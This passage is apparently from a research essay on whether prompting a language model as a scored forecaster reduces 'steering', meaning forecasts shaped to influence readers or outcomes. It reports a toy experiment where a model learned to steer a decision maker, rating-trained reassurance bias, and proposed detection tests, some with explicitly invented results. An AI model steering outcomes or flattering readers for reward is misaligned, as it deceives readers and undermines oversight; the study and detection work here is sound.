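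Suppose the developer makes four forecasts of the bank's future, prints one and scores all four against what happens. If three forecasts put the chance of a run at 90% and the printed one puts it at 100%, the actual chance is 94.6%. The printed forecast has an expected score of 0.054, and the others have 0.053. The more predictable event improves all four scores, so the benefit cancels out when they are compared, as it does with relative scores on forecasting platforms.

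Comparing four forecasts also has a weakness. If three say 10% and the newspaper happens to print the fourth, at 90%, the run becomes 90% likely. The printed forecast then has an expected score of 0.09, and the others have 0.73. If the newspaper had printed one of the others, the result would have been the reverse. Training would therefore strengthen whichever forecast was printed, and after a few rounds the model might always predict runs, even though the feedback was accurate and nobody intended this.

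In an experiment in *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), a model learned to influence outcomes in a small artificial world. A simulated decision maker had eight possible actions, each with eight possible outcomes. The model predicted the outcome of each action, and the decision maker was more likely to choose actions whose predicted outcomes it preferred. Training scored only the model's prediction for the chosen action, and accounted for how its predictions had affected the choice.

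The model learned to steer the decision maker toward actions with predictable results. Its predictions for the chosen actions became very accurate, but its predictions across all eight actions improved early on and then got worse. The decision maker's satisfaction stopped rising at about the same time. Hudson reports no major change in the results when the model was first pretrained on historical data, so starting with harmless training didn't prevent the steering.

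Hudson then stopped rewarding this habit in models that had already learned it, which is like going back to training on historical data. The habit weakened, but more slowly and by less than under a method that made two predictions compete. A developer therefore can't assume that going back to historical data will quickly undo what a model learned from live training.

This is evidence that rewarding influence can produce it, but the experiment made learning it unusually easy. The training procedure calculated exactly how a small change in each prediction would affect the decision maker. A model trained on published forecasts would have no such calculation for depositors, and would have to discover their reactions by trial and error, from outcomes that also depend on many other things.

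Steering can also spread without any training on published forecasts. Hudson lists economic competition as one way it might arise. If a newspaper tries two models and keeps the one with the better published record, it will prefer the one that publishes a forecast of 100% over the one that publishes 90%. The same selection problem arose with influential human forecasters.

### What do readers' ratings reward?

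Companies also train chat models on people's ratings of their answers. Readers rate a forecast about Northgate before anyone knows whether it is right. The rating can depend on how careful the reasoning looks, but it also depends on how the answer makes the reader feel, and a depositor may prefer to hear that the bank is fine. The reader's reaction directly determines the reward, whereas in outcome training it matters only if it changes the event.

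Developers usually limit how far this training can move a model from its original behavior. For the most common kind of limit, there is a formula for the ideal result:

P_new(text | prompt) ∝ P_old(text | prompt) × exp(reward / β),

where a larger β means a stricter limit. Text with a high rating becomes more likely, in proportion to how likely it was before. In effect, the model behaves as though it had learned that its text would be well received.

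When a model imitates many sources, the formula gives more weight to those that tend to write well-rated text. It also makes the model's imitation of each source more likely to produce such text than the real source would be. Naming a source in the prompt can largely undo the first effect, but not the second.

Suppose a columnist would reassure depositors in 40% of articles and a scored forecaster would do so in 20% of entries, regardless of the evidence. If ratings triple the odds of reassurance, the model's imitation of the columnist reassures readers 67% of the time, and its imitation of the forecaster does so 43% of the time. Switching to the forecaster still helps, but the imitation reassures more than twice as often as the real forecaster, and the user can't tell this from the prompt.

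The table compares the training signals discussed so far.

| What training rewards | Can influence earn a reward? | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting existing text | No | How the training works |
| Accuracy on past questions | No | How the training works |
| Accuracy on live, unpublished questions | Not unless someone acts on the forecasts | How the training works |
| Accuracy of published forecasts | Yes, if readers can change the outcome | Hudson's toy experiment, and the bank example |
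| Readers' ratings | Yes, through their reaction to the text | How the training works |

A "yes" in the table means that training would favor steering if the model happened to do it. Hudson's experiment doesn't show whether a large language model would learn to steer from real deployment, or how much.

### Would the tendency survive a change of author?

Suppose training has left a chat model with a habit of reassuring people, and a user asks it to write an entry as a scored forecaster. Whether the habit carries over to the forecast depends on what the model learned, and there are at least two possibilities.

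Training may have taught the model that the assistant reassures people. If so, the habit is specific to the assistant, and a prompt that actually gets the model to imitate another author would avoid it. A page of entries copied from a forecasting platform would do this better than an instruction to adopt a persona, because the assistant is still the likely author after such an instruction.

Alternatively, training may have changed something that the model uses for every author, such as its estimate of how often banks fail or its general preference for comforting words. This is easy to imagine because a model uses the same parameters whoever it imitates. If the change shifted the log-odds of a bank run equally for every author, a shift of −1 would lower a columnist's 40% to about 20% and a forecaster's 10% to about 4%. The forecaster's number would still look professional and give no sign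 of bias.

The formula for training on ratings doesn't determine which of these happens, because it describes the ideal result for the prompts used in training, which are mostly conversations with an assistant. How the model responds to a page from a forecasting platform again depends on how its training generalizes.

Some of the evidence already described is indirectly relevant. The false beliefs that Slocum and colleagues trained into models mostly survived instructions to question them, so a prompt doesn't reliably remove what training has put in. But any author might share a false belief, whereas a habit of reassuring people could be part of one character. In Hudson's experiment, a habit outlasted the reward that produced it, at least for a while, but that model had no authors to switch between. The results for outcome-trained forecasters measure accuracy, calibration and searching, so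 they don't show whether a model's tendency to steer would persist when it switched authors.

Some of the tendency to steer is probably tied to the assistant, and some is shared with the other authors the model imitates. A test would have to separate the imitated author's steering from the model's own, since comparing two prompts would miss any steering that occurs under both. Until someone runs such a test on a particular model, its training records are probably a better guide than the prompt. A model trained only on text and past questions has had much less opportunity to learn steering than one trained on ratings or on its own published forecasts.

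### When the best record belongs to an AI

There is another way for the model's own kind of behavior to enter the forecast. The imitated author may be an AI.

Hubinger and colleagues explain this with chess. If someone in 1990 had asked a predictive model for an exceptionally strong game, its most likely players would have been the best humans. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game was almost certainly played by a computer. The stronger the requested game, the more likely the model is to imitate a computer.

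They also give an example in which a model seems to have inferred that it was imitating an AI. When they asked text-davinci-002 for an article on the future of AI, it ended the article with a line crediting "an AI writer". When they asked for the author's name before the article, it gave a made-up person called Sophia. The model may have predicted an AI author because its own text was typical of an AI. But this version had some further training after pretraining, which Hubinger and colleagues note could have made it more likely to call itself an AI.

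AI is overtaking the best human forecasters, as it overtook the best chess players. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that superforecasters still led the best AI systems on ForecastBench by 0.017 Brier points in January 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the gap had probably closed. By then, Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from forecasting platforms. On the benchmark's other questions, which come from statistical series, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

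Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people working mostly alone, without the discussion and updating that make them accurate. It also asks whether the leading systems make their own forecasts or mostly reuse market prices. This is a fair question, because the Forecasting Research Institute found in 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt.

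Results from Metaculus avoid the objection about old forecasts, because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot. Bots took four of the top ten places, up from one the season before.

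*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, a separate tournament open to both humans and bots. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and wrote before the tournament had ended.

For the source prompt, the number of AIs among the authors who fit the description matters far more than whether the best human is still slightly better than the best AI. Wilson counts 274 bots in the summer tournament. If a prompt describes a top-ten finish in a recent Metaculus tournament, the author is about as likely to be a bot as a person. The model's own estimate may be out of date, since it depends on what its training data contained about forecasting. A model trained on little text from 2026 will probably still treat the author as human.

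The earlier reasons to expect restraint from scored forecasters relied on human habits, such as leaving the comment box empty and guarding good arguments from rivals. A bot may do neither. Its developer may have trained it on outcomes or ratings, and imitating it would then bring back the tendencies the user hoped to avoid. If the model takes the author to be a copy of itself, the prompt gives it almost nothing to imitate. Hubinger and colleagues observe that any output is then a correct prediction, because whatever the model writes is what its copy would have written.

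They are most concerned about much more powerful systems, whose outputs could be dangerous even in a rough imitation. Nothing suggests that the bots on Metaculus are like that. For a newspaper in 2026, the problem is milder. The user chose an author for its restraint and may instead have got one whose restraint nobody has examined.

The tournament results show that many of the best forecasters are AIs, and the text-davinci-002 example suggests that a model can conclude that an AI wrote its own text. The other two claims, that asking for a better record makes current models imitate AIs more often and that this would lead to more steering, are inferences from how a good predictor should behave.

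### Asking for an ordinary human record

Hubinger and colleagues respond to the chess problem by proposing to ask for less. If people often achieve what is requested, the model has little reason to suspect that the author is an AI. The researchers suggest listing increasingly demanding requests, measuring how the results improve, and stopping when they no longer do, since more demanding requests would then add risk without adding ability.

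For Northgate, the list might run from a typical participant, to one in the top quarter, to the forecaster ranked 9th of 3,100. The user should compare them on questions that readers can't affect, such as temperatures in Dallas, because a better Brier score on bank runs could come from the forecast's influence on readers. If the top-quarter participant scores as well as the 9th-ranked forecaster, the user should ask for the top-quarter participant.

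The drawback is that an ideal predictor of an average forecaster makes an average forecaster's mistakes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 comparison, the general public's median forecast had dropped from 2nd to 22nd on the leaderboard within a year as models overtook it. Asking a leading model to forecast like the public would, if it worked, lose most of that progress.

The user can easily recover part of the loss by averaging several forecasts. Suppose typical participants are right on average, but their forecasts scatter around the true probability with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. This scatter adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to the expected Brier score, which is more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. Averaging ten independently generated forecasts reduces the added error to about 0.002. xAI similarly averaged eight forecasts from one model for its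 ForecastBench entry, although it wasn't imitating typical participants. Averaging can't correct a mistake that most participants share, such as a tendency to expect bank runs after reading about one.

Asking for the crowd's median on a platform that excludes bots gives the user much the same benefit in a single step, so the user gives up less than by asking for an ordinary individual's forecast. But the median may still be less accurate than the best systems, and even if the real median is accurate, a model may not predict it well.

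The user could instead keep the excellent record but add dates to it. A forecaster who finished near the top of her platform every year from 2015 to 2020 was almost certainly human, since no AI could compete with her then. The sample prompt already helps a little by calling the forecaster "she". But her entry on Northgate would still date from December 2026, and de Neufville writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. So even a faithful imitation of her might include some of an AI's judgment about the bank.

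## What have tests of forecaster prompts shown so far?

Many people who build forecasting systems already tell the model that it is an expert forecaster, and several researchers have tested what this does. They mostly measured accuracy rather than steering, but their results also show how much a model's forecasts change when the prompt describes an author, states a goal or gives someone else's estimate.

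### Thirty-eight prompts

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues gave 100 yes-or-no questions to four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. One question was whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of the year. All the questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The researchers preregistered their procedure and analysis plan.

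A control prompt only asked for a probability, and 37 others added to it or changed it. One told the model that it was a highly accurate superforecaster, known for well-calibrated predictions. Another explained that a Brier score would measure the forecast's accuracy. The table shows these two and some others. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
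|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 13.4 points |
| Short superforecaster persona | −0.001 | 17.1 points |
| Explanation of the Brier score | +0.006 | 14.8 points |
| Tip for a perfect forecast | +0.006 | 16.0 points |
| Three worked examples | +0.007 | 15.4 points |
| Start from how often similar events happen | −0.011 | 15.9 points |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 points |
| Propose five answers, then choose one | +0.033 | 17.5 points |

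Only the last two changes were statistically significant, and both made the forecasts worse. The Bayesian prompt told the model to start with a prior probability and update it for each new piece of information. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models may have copied the look of Bayesian updating without doing the reasoning. In a simpler analysis that ignored differences between questions and models, three prompts improved accuracy, including the one about similar events, but the main analysis did not confirm this.

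The persona's effect has a standard error of about 0.005, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a gain of 0.012 to a loss of 0.010. The study therefore rules out a large gain for these models, but not a gain half as large as the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters.

The persona did seem to change the forecasts, which were on average 3.7 percentage points further from 50% than the control's, although both sets averaged 45.3%. The researchers didn't test whether chance could explain this difference. If it is real, calling the model a superforecaster moved its forecasts closer to certainty without making them more accurate.

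The prompt with worked examples is the study's closest match to a copied platform page. Its three examples gave probabilities of 65%, 40% and 55%, each with a short explanation in a forecaster's voice. The models' average forecast rose from 45.3% to 47.2%, slightly closer to the examples' average of 53%. But the examples weren't copied from a real platform, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a prompt with ten genuine entries.

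All these models had to forecast without any news. Their average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, not much better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. A real superforecaster would begin by reading about the question, and a persona can't supply facts that the model doesn't have.

A second study used the same questions but longer prompts, and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. None of its 18 prompts significantly improved accuracy. A long superforecaster persona, with advice on base rates and on balancing overconfidence against underconfidence, changed the Brier score by −0.002. The only significant effect came from a prompt written by superforecasters, which worsened the score by 0.023. It asked the model to think of related events and estimate the odds if each happened.

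### Does a new persona produce a new forecaster?

A persona might fail to improve accuracy because the model imitates a new author who is no more accurate, or because the model hardly changes which author it imitates. *Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025) provides some evidence for the second explanation.

Researchers asked GPT-4o to answer the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey about inflation, growth and unemployment in the euro area. The model answered 50 rounds of the survey as each of 2,368 economic experts, such as a financial economist who compares the euro area's business cycle with that of the United States. It also gave 100 forecasts per round without a persona. The personas did not measurably improve accuracy.

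The personas' forecasts also varied much less than the human experts' forecasts. In a typical round, the experts' forecasts of inflation for the current year had a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.03 for the personas. The middle half of the personas' forecasts were usually identical.

If the descriptions had made the model imitate more than 2,000 different economists, we would expect their forecasts to differ more. But there are other reasons for the agreement. Every prompt included the same central bank press release and the same current economic data. The researchers also kept only the personas that another model rated as neutral, which removed, for example, a technologist who saw the central bank as an obstacle to growth. Changing the persona might matter more if some of the personas had an agenda.

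By contrast, Iadisernia and Camassa report that personas mattered in an earlier study by Hansen and colleagues. The study based them on the education, jobs and employers of actual participants in the equivalent US survey, and accuracy fell when a generic forecaster replaced them. Specific facts about a real person may help a model more than a general description of an expert, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure that this explains their different results.

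### Forecasts in a story

A more drastic change of source does affect accuracy. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave twelve language models 334 Metaculus questions with summaries of relevant news. In one version, Lu told the models they were superforecasters and asked them to reason through each question. In the other, Lu had them write a film script, set after the question's resolution date, in which Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, two well-known forecasting experts, discuss the event and mention the probability their forecasting models had given it.

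Eleven of the twelve models did worse with the script. OpenAI's o3 had the best score with the direct prompt, 0.135, but worsened to 0.199 with the script. Only Qwen3-235B improved, slightly, from 0.192 to 0.187. Lu also tested the models on another 130 questions, using news collected on the day each question opened. Ten of the twelve did worse with the script on these questions, but o3's score worsened much less, from 0.138 to 0.154.

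This result supports the worry that a model may treat an unusual prompt as fiction and forecast accordingly. Accuracy fell even though the script named two people with strong reputations. However, the two prompts also differed in other ways. The script had to be under 150 words, its characters' models were never wrong, and it left out the instructions to weigh evidence on both sides. Any of these could have hurt accuracy, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the drop came from the fictional setting.

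### The goal of a low Brier score

Lu's direct prompt tells the model to "maximize the accuracy of these probability judgments by minimizing the Brier scores" that they receive, and Schoenegger and colleagues' long persona contains almost the same sentence. Shorter prompts simply call the model a superforecaster. One that *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reproduces describes it as an expert superforecaster who knows Tetlock's work.

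The sentence equates accuracy with a low Brier score. That is fine for the temperature at a French airport, one of the subjects in the 100-question set, because no forecast can change it. For the newspaper's bank, however, an exaggerated 100% gets a better expected score than an accurate 90%, so a model that followed the instruction literally would tell depositors that a run was certain.

The models from 2024 probably did not follow such instructions so literally. The prompt that offered a tip promised $100 for a perfect forecast of 0% or 100%, and $2 less for each percentage point closer to 50%. A forecaster who cared only about the tip would always answer 0% or 100%, 50 points from the middle. With this prompt, the models' forecasts moved only from 13.4 to 16.0 points away from 50%, a smaller shift than with the persona prompt, which offered no reward. Models trained with more reinforcement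 learning might follow a stated goal more closely.

Scoring rules seem to matter more when developers use them in training. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained models with five proper scoring rules as the reward. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, while the one trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score and the best calibration.

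Even if the wording has little effect, there is no good reason to ask for the wrong thing. A user could replace the sentence about Brier scores with this:

> State the probability that you honestly believe, given the evidence. Assume that your forecast will stay sealed until the question resolves.

The first sentence is a request for a belief instead of a score. The second is a request for the probability of a run if no forecast is published, and that probability may no longer be accurate once the newspaper prints it.

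A newspaper that wants its forecast to be right after publication would have to ask for a fixed point instead, and there are three to choose from in the invented bank example. The sealed version seems better for limiting steering, although a capable model may realize that the newspaper will publish the forecast anyway.

### Showing the model the crowd's number

Many forecasting prompts include a prediction market's current price. Kim and colleagues tested how much this helps on 856 contracts about whether a company would say a particular word on its next earnings call. They gave GPT-5.1 recent news and the transcript of the previous call, then added the market's probability in different ways.

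| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model with news and transcript only | 0.199 |
| Model with the market's probability added as plain text | 0.167 |
| Model told to start from the market's probability and revise it | 0.147 |
| Market's probability alone | 0.140 |
| Weighted average: 70% market, 30% revised forecast | 0.139 |

The model's forecasts became much more accurate when it revised them using the market's number, but they were still slightly less accurate than the market's. The revised forecast and the market disagreed about which outcome was more likely in 70 cases, and the market was closer to the truth in 42 of them. The weighted average beat the market by only 0.001, which could easily be luck.

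Showing a model the crowd's forecast differs from asking it to write as the crowd. A model given a crowd forecast of 12% for Northgate uses it as evidence but still gives its own forecast, so it can still skew the answer. A prompt that ends with "Community Prediction:" and gives no number asks the model to write the crowd's forecast instead of its own.

Using a model's forecast as evidence can limit the model's influence if the user then averages that forecast with the market's price. With Kim and colleagues' weights, a model that raised its forecast by 10 points would raise the published forecast by only 3. But someone who pushed the market's price up by 10 points would raise the published forecast by at least 7, and by more if the model followed the price. Kim and colleagues used past prices and did not study what happens when traders react to the model's forecasts.

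An automated prompt search at Metaculus comes closer to testing whether a model can imitate the crowd. Wilson started with a prompt that casts the model as a professional forecaster at a job interview. Another model then produced variations, combined the most successful ones and repeated this until it had 100 prompts. Wilson scored each prompt by how closely its forecasts matched the Community Prediction on questions that were still open, then tested the best few on 230 other questions. Copying the Community Prediction exactly would have scored 38.8, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.

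The search helped some models and not others. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, improved from about −6 to 12 with one of its two best prompts. GPT-4.1 improved from 15 to 22, but DeepSeek-R1 fell from 20 to 18 even with the best prompt found for it. The prompts that suited GPT-4.1 also helped OpenAI's o4-mini but made Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 worse, so a prompt that works on one model needs another test before use on a different one. Since every search began with a forecaster persona, the results can't show whether the persona helped.

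This way of scoring doesn't require waiting for the outcomes, but it penalizes a model for being more accurate than the crowd. If the crowd and the model both forecast 10%, the model's expected score is 53.1. If the model correctly forecasts 5% instead, its expected score falls to 50.1. A search of this kind will therefore favor prompts that reproduce the crowd's mistakes, including any tendency to exaggerate the danger of a bank run.

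### Copied forecasts

A model may have seen the crowd's forecast even when the prompt leaves it out. Paleka and colleagues point out that many test questions come from forecasting platforms, where people may have been discussing them for years. On Manifold, for instance, people had been placing and explaining bets since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025. Such forecasts could be in a model's training data, or the model could find them with a search engine, so a model that matches the crowd may only have copied its forecast.

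Lu's superforecaster prompt includes an instruction to refer to human predictions from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus where they exist. If such a prompt improved accuracy, the improvement could come entirely from looking up those predictions rather than from the persona.

Copying could also make a platform-style prompt look more effective than it is. A prompt that closely resembles a real question page might lead the model to recall the forecasts from that page. The model would then seem accurate and restrained on old questions because it was repeating what restrained people had said. It would have no forecasts to repeat for a new question about Northgate, so any habits of its own could affect its answer more.

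Paleka and colleagues propose that tests measure how much a model improves on the crowd's forecast. Testers could then safely show the model that forecast. This would reveal whether the model adds useful information. It wouldn't detect steering in a forecast that copied the crowd's, because the copy would show no improvement whether or not the crowd's forecast was biased.

### Telling the model what the answer is for

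A user might naturally tell the model what the forecast is for, such as tomorrow's front page. *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (Cao, Jiang and Xu, 2026) found that a single sentence about purpose can change a model's output in a different task.

In one test, GPT-4o-mini was given transcripts of earnings calls by S&P 500 companies and asked to rate each company's business sentiment from −1 to 1. The two versions of the prompt were identical except for a statement in one that the rating would later help to predict the company's stock return for that month. Since the task was to rate sentiment, this statement should not have changed the ratings.

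Stating the purpose did make a difference for months before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. The researchers calculated the return from buying the fifth of companies with the highest ratings and selling the fifth with the lowest. This earned 1.55% a month when the prompt stated the purpose and 1.07% when it didn't. After the cutoff, the two versions earned almost the same, 2.27% and 2.24%. Stating the purpose seems to have led the model to use information about later returns from its training data, which had none for months after the cutoff. The researchers found the same pattern when they used ratings of competition to predict earnings, and when they repeated the stock-return test with Gemini 2.5.

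One example involves First Republic Bank, which held an earnings call on April 24, 2023, after losing many of its deposits. Regulators seized the bank on May 1. The researchers asked GPT-5, a reasoning model, to rate the bank's sentiment for the month ending April 28. Without a stated purpose, it gave 0.3 and described the mood as cautiously optimistic. When told that the rating would help to predict returns, it gave −0.55, and its written reasoning included the May 1 failure, which nobody on the call could have known about.

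Cao and colleagues found about the same effect as with an explicit statement of purpose when the prompt stated no purpose but followed a short exchange about whether sentiment predicts stock returns. They also told the model to check its own rating for hindsight and correct it, which removed about 45% of the effect. The remaining effect was only weakly significant.

Cao and colleagues interpret this as the model adjusting its answer to suit the user's goal, a habit they trace to training on human feedback. A simpler explanation may be that the word "returns" cues the model to use what it learned about a company's returns, much as a web address can make it write like a particular site. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Under either explanation, the model was using information about the past, and nothing suggests that it was trying to affect what anyone would do.

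The study still suggests leaving the newspaper, the front page and the worried depositors out of the Northgate prompt and any earlier messages in the same conversation. The sealed wording proposed above is safer than an instruction to ignore the effect on depositors, because that instruction would tell the model who will read the forecast. Anyone comparing source prompts should also use events after the model's knowledge cutoff. Otherwise a prompt might appear to improve forecasting when it has only helped the model remember what happened.

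### How much steering could these tests miss?

A prompt could remove a serious amount of steering without a visible effect on accuracy. Suppose a model's forecasts don't affect the outcomes and are right on average, except that the model raises each one by 4 percentage points. This adds 0.04², or 0.0016, to the expected Brier score. A source prompt that eliminated the shift would improve the score by that amount, which is less than a third of the standard error in Schoenegger and colleagues' study. The study would have needed about 4,500 questions instead of 100 for an effect of that size to reach two standard errors. If the model raised only the one forecast in twenty that readers could act on, the improvement would shrink to 0.00008.

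A consistent shift in one direction would be easier to see in the average forecast, which was 45.3% with and without the short persona. But a model that steers might raise some forecasts and lower others, depending on which outcomes it favors, which could leave the average unchanged. It would also have little reason to steer in these tests, since the researchers weren't publishing its forecasts to people who could change the outcomes. The accuracy scores also wouldn't have changed if a persona had made the accompanying explanation calmer or more frightening.

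## How could one measure whether source conditioning reduces steering?

A test of steering, unlike the accuracy studies, has to change the audience and keep everything else the same. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a simple test in an appendix. Researchers tell the model they will try to do whatever it says, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They also ask the same question after telling the model they will ignore its answer. If the model names simpler experiments when the researchers plan to follow its answer, it may be choosing a future that is easy to predict.

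One could ask the model the same forecasting question about a bank in two prompts, one saying that tomorrow's newspaper will print its answer and the other saying that the editor will delete the answer unread. Comparing the answers is a sensible start, but a difference between them doesn't prove that the model is steering.

### Honest forecasts also change

An honest forecast may also depend on whether the newspaper prints it. The question about experiments is especially hard to interpret because, if the researchers will run any experiment the model names, almost any experiment is a correct prediction, and naming a simple one is no less honest than naming a complicated one. With a numerical forecast, testers who know how readers respond can calculate in advance what different forecasters would say.

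Suppose a play has a 30% chance of selling out if nobody publishes a forecast. If the local newspaper publishes a forecast p, readers hurry to book when p is high and take their time when it is low, and the chance becomes

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p.

A consequence-blind model ignores this response and says 30% whether or not the newspaper prints its forecast. An honest model that allows for its effect looks for the fixed point, where p = 0.2 + 0.4p, and says 33%. For a model that maximises its score, we put f(p) into the expected Brier score:

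p² − 2p f(p) + f(p) = 0.2 + 0.2p².

This is lowest when p is 0, so such a model tells readers that the play has no chance of selling out.

| How the model chooses its forecast | Forecast if nobody reads it | Forecast in the newspaper | Chance of a sell-out after publication | Expected Brier score after publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 30% | 30% | 32% | 0.218 |
| Honestly allows for its effect | 30% | 33% | 33% | 0.222 |
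| Maximises its score | 30% | 0% | 20% | 0.200 |

Of the three forecasts, only the honest one is accurate after publication, but it has the worst expected score. Testers should therefore look at where the forecast moves as well as whether it moves. A rise of about 3 points fits honesty, no change fits blindness, and a drop to zero suggests the model is steering for its score. A model that favored the theatre might forecast 100%, which would raise the chance of a sell-out to 60%, still 40 points below the forecast.

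Testers could easily miss a rise of 3 points. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, testers would need about 320 answers to each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Detection is easier when the outcome responds more strongly to the forecast. With f(p) = 0.1 + 0.75p and the same 30% starting chance, the honest forecast is 40%, the best-scoring forecast is still 0%, and testers need only about 35 answers to each prompt.

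The prompt also has to include information about how readers respond. Giving the formula would turn the forecast into an algebra exercise, and the model might give the fixed point because that is the usual answer to such exercises. A better prompt would describe how earlier plays sold after the newspaper printed various forecasts. Testers should still include the formula in a few questions to check whether the model can do the calculation. Otherwise, a model that is only bad at the calculation may seem not to account for its forecast's effect on sales.

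For real readers, testers would have to measure the response. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes intervention testing to detect whether predictions change outcomes. Testers could, for example, show volunteers randomly chosen forecasts about something harmless, such as whether they will stay for an optional quiz. Suppose 28% of the volunteers stay after reading a forecast of 20%, and 52% stay after reading a forecast of 80%. The slope is (0.52 − 0.28)/(0.8 − 0.2), or 0.4, and the line through the two points is again f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p. Testers could check whether the response is a straight line by showing another group a forecast of 50%. If it is, about 40% of that group should stay.

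Testers can also ask a question whose honest answer doesn't depend on who reads it. Boeken and colleagues show that a forecast can affect an outcome only through people's reaction to it, so a forecast that takes the reaction as given doesn't need to account for its own effect. Suppose only the theatre's manager will see the forecast, and she will use it to decide whether to buy advertising. Testers ask for the chance of a sell-out with advertising and the chance without it. If she has no information about demand that the model lacks, honest forecasts should be the same whether or not she reads them. If the model gives 60% and 30% when nobody will read the answer, but 80% and 20% when the manager will, it is exaggerating the value of advertising to her.

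### Two accurate forecasts

In the theatre example, a model that favors one outcome has to give an inaccurate forecast to bring it about. Checking accuracy would not detect steering when the model can choose between equally accurate forecasts.

Suppose a town council will vote on closing a street to cars, and without a forecast the chance of closure is 50%. Undecided members like to vote with the winning side, so a published forecast above 50% raises the chance to 80%, and one below 50% lowers it to 20%. The prompt rules out a forecast of exactly 50%. Forecasts of 80% and 20% would each be accurate if published, and each has an expected Brier score of 0.16, which no other forecast beats. Optimising for the score therefore doesn't determine which of the two a model gives.

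A single answer of 80% therefore doesn't reveal the model's motives, but a consistent preference over many such questions shows which direction it favors. If a model has no preference, a split of 61 to 39 or wider over 100 unrelated questions will happen by chance less than 4% of the time.

The direction could reflect a tendency to give high numbers rather than to favor a particular outcome. To separate the two, testers should ask whether the street will close in half the trials and whether it will stay open in the other half. A model that answers 80% to both questions tends toward high numbers, while one that answers 80% for closing and 20% for staying open leans toward closure under both wordings.

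Testers would have to decide beforehand which outcomes count as the same direction across topics, such as the less harmful outcome or the one that costs less public money. Otherwise they could find some pattern afterwards in almost any set of answers. They should also check that the model answers about 50% when nobody will read its forecast. A model that already rates councils as likely to close streets might start at 60% and honestly adjust to 80%.

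Testers should report the direction of any preference as well as its size, so that a newspaper can decide whether it minds.

### A proposed experiment

A larger experiment could address these questions by varying the source, the audience and the format separately. The design below is a proposal, and all its example results are invented.

| Source in the prompt | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| None | Shows how the model forecasts when asked directly |
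| Anonymous entry on a scored platform | Tests a scored author with little influence |
| Top-ranked forecaster on that platform | Tests a scored author who may have followers |
| Reference work | Tests an author with rules about wording but no score |
| Unscored pundit | Tests an author who makes forecasts but whom nobody scores |
| Invented platform | Tests whether the style of a scored platform is enough without a real one behind it |

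For each source, the prompt would say that nobody will read the answer, that one decision-maker will use it, or that a newspaper will publish it. Each combination of source and audience would have two formats, a number alone and a number with a rationale of about 100 words. With six sources, that makes 36 versions of every question.

The most informative comparison is between the anonymous platform entry and the unscored pundit, with both giving only a number. The two prompts should have the same layout and length and differ only in a line about the author, which mentions either the platform's scoring or the pundit's weekly column. Testers would then compare how much steering increases for each author when the audience changes from nobody to the public. Comparing the platform entry with a bare question would be less useful, because a formal page that ends where a number should go might reduce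 steering no matter who the author is.

Testers could count an answer to the theatre question as steering if it is below 25% or above 38%, which allows about 5 points of error around the blind and honest forecasts. Some answers will fall outside this range by mistake, so the baseline is how often that happens when nobody reads the answers.

| Author | Outside the range, no readers | Outside the range, public | Increase |
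|---|---|---|---|
| Unscored pundit | 5% | 20% | 15 points |
| Anonymous platform entry | 5% | 10% | 5 points |

The platform entry would then have reduced steering by 10 points, and brevity couldn't explain the difference because both authors gave only a number.

Caution is harder to rule out, because subtracting the baseline removes an author's general habit of giving low or high numbers but not a habit of keeping every forecast close to 50%. If a pundit forecasts 30% without readers and 0% in the newspaper, a cautious author who steers in the same way but halves every distance from 50% would forecast 40% and 25%. The cautious author's drop is 15 points instead of 30, even though the steering is the same.

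Testers could use two methods to check whether naming a source reduces steering or only makes the model more cautious. They could add a prompt that names no source and asks for a brief, cautious forecast. If it reduces steering as much as the platform entry does, users don't need the platform. They could also use the questions with two accurate forecasts and count only which side of 50% the model chooses. A cautious model might say 45% instead of 20%, but both forecasts are below 50%, so the count would be the same.

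Effects of small changes in wording could also be mistaken for effects of the audience. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gave models decisions in several supposedly equivalent wordings and found that weaker models' thresholds for acting varied systematically with the wording, while the strongest models' thresholds hardly changed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites research on flattery in which rephrasing a user's message substantially changed a model's behavior. Each audience should therefore be described in several equivalent wordings. Differences in a model's answers across those wordings would show how large an effect phrasing alone could have.

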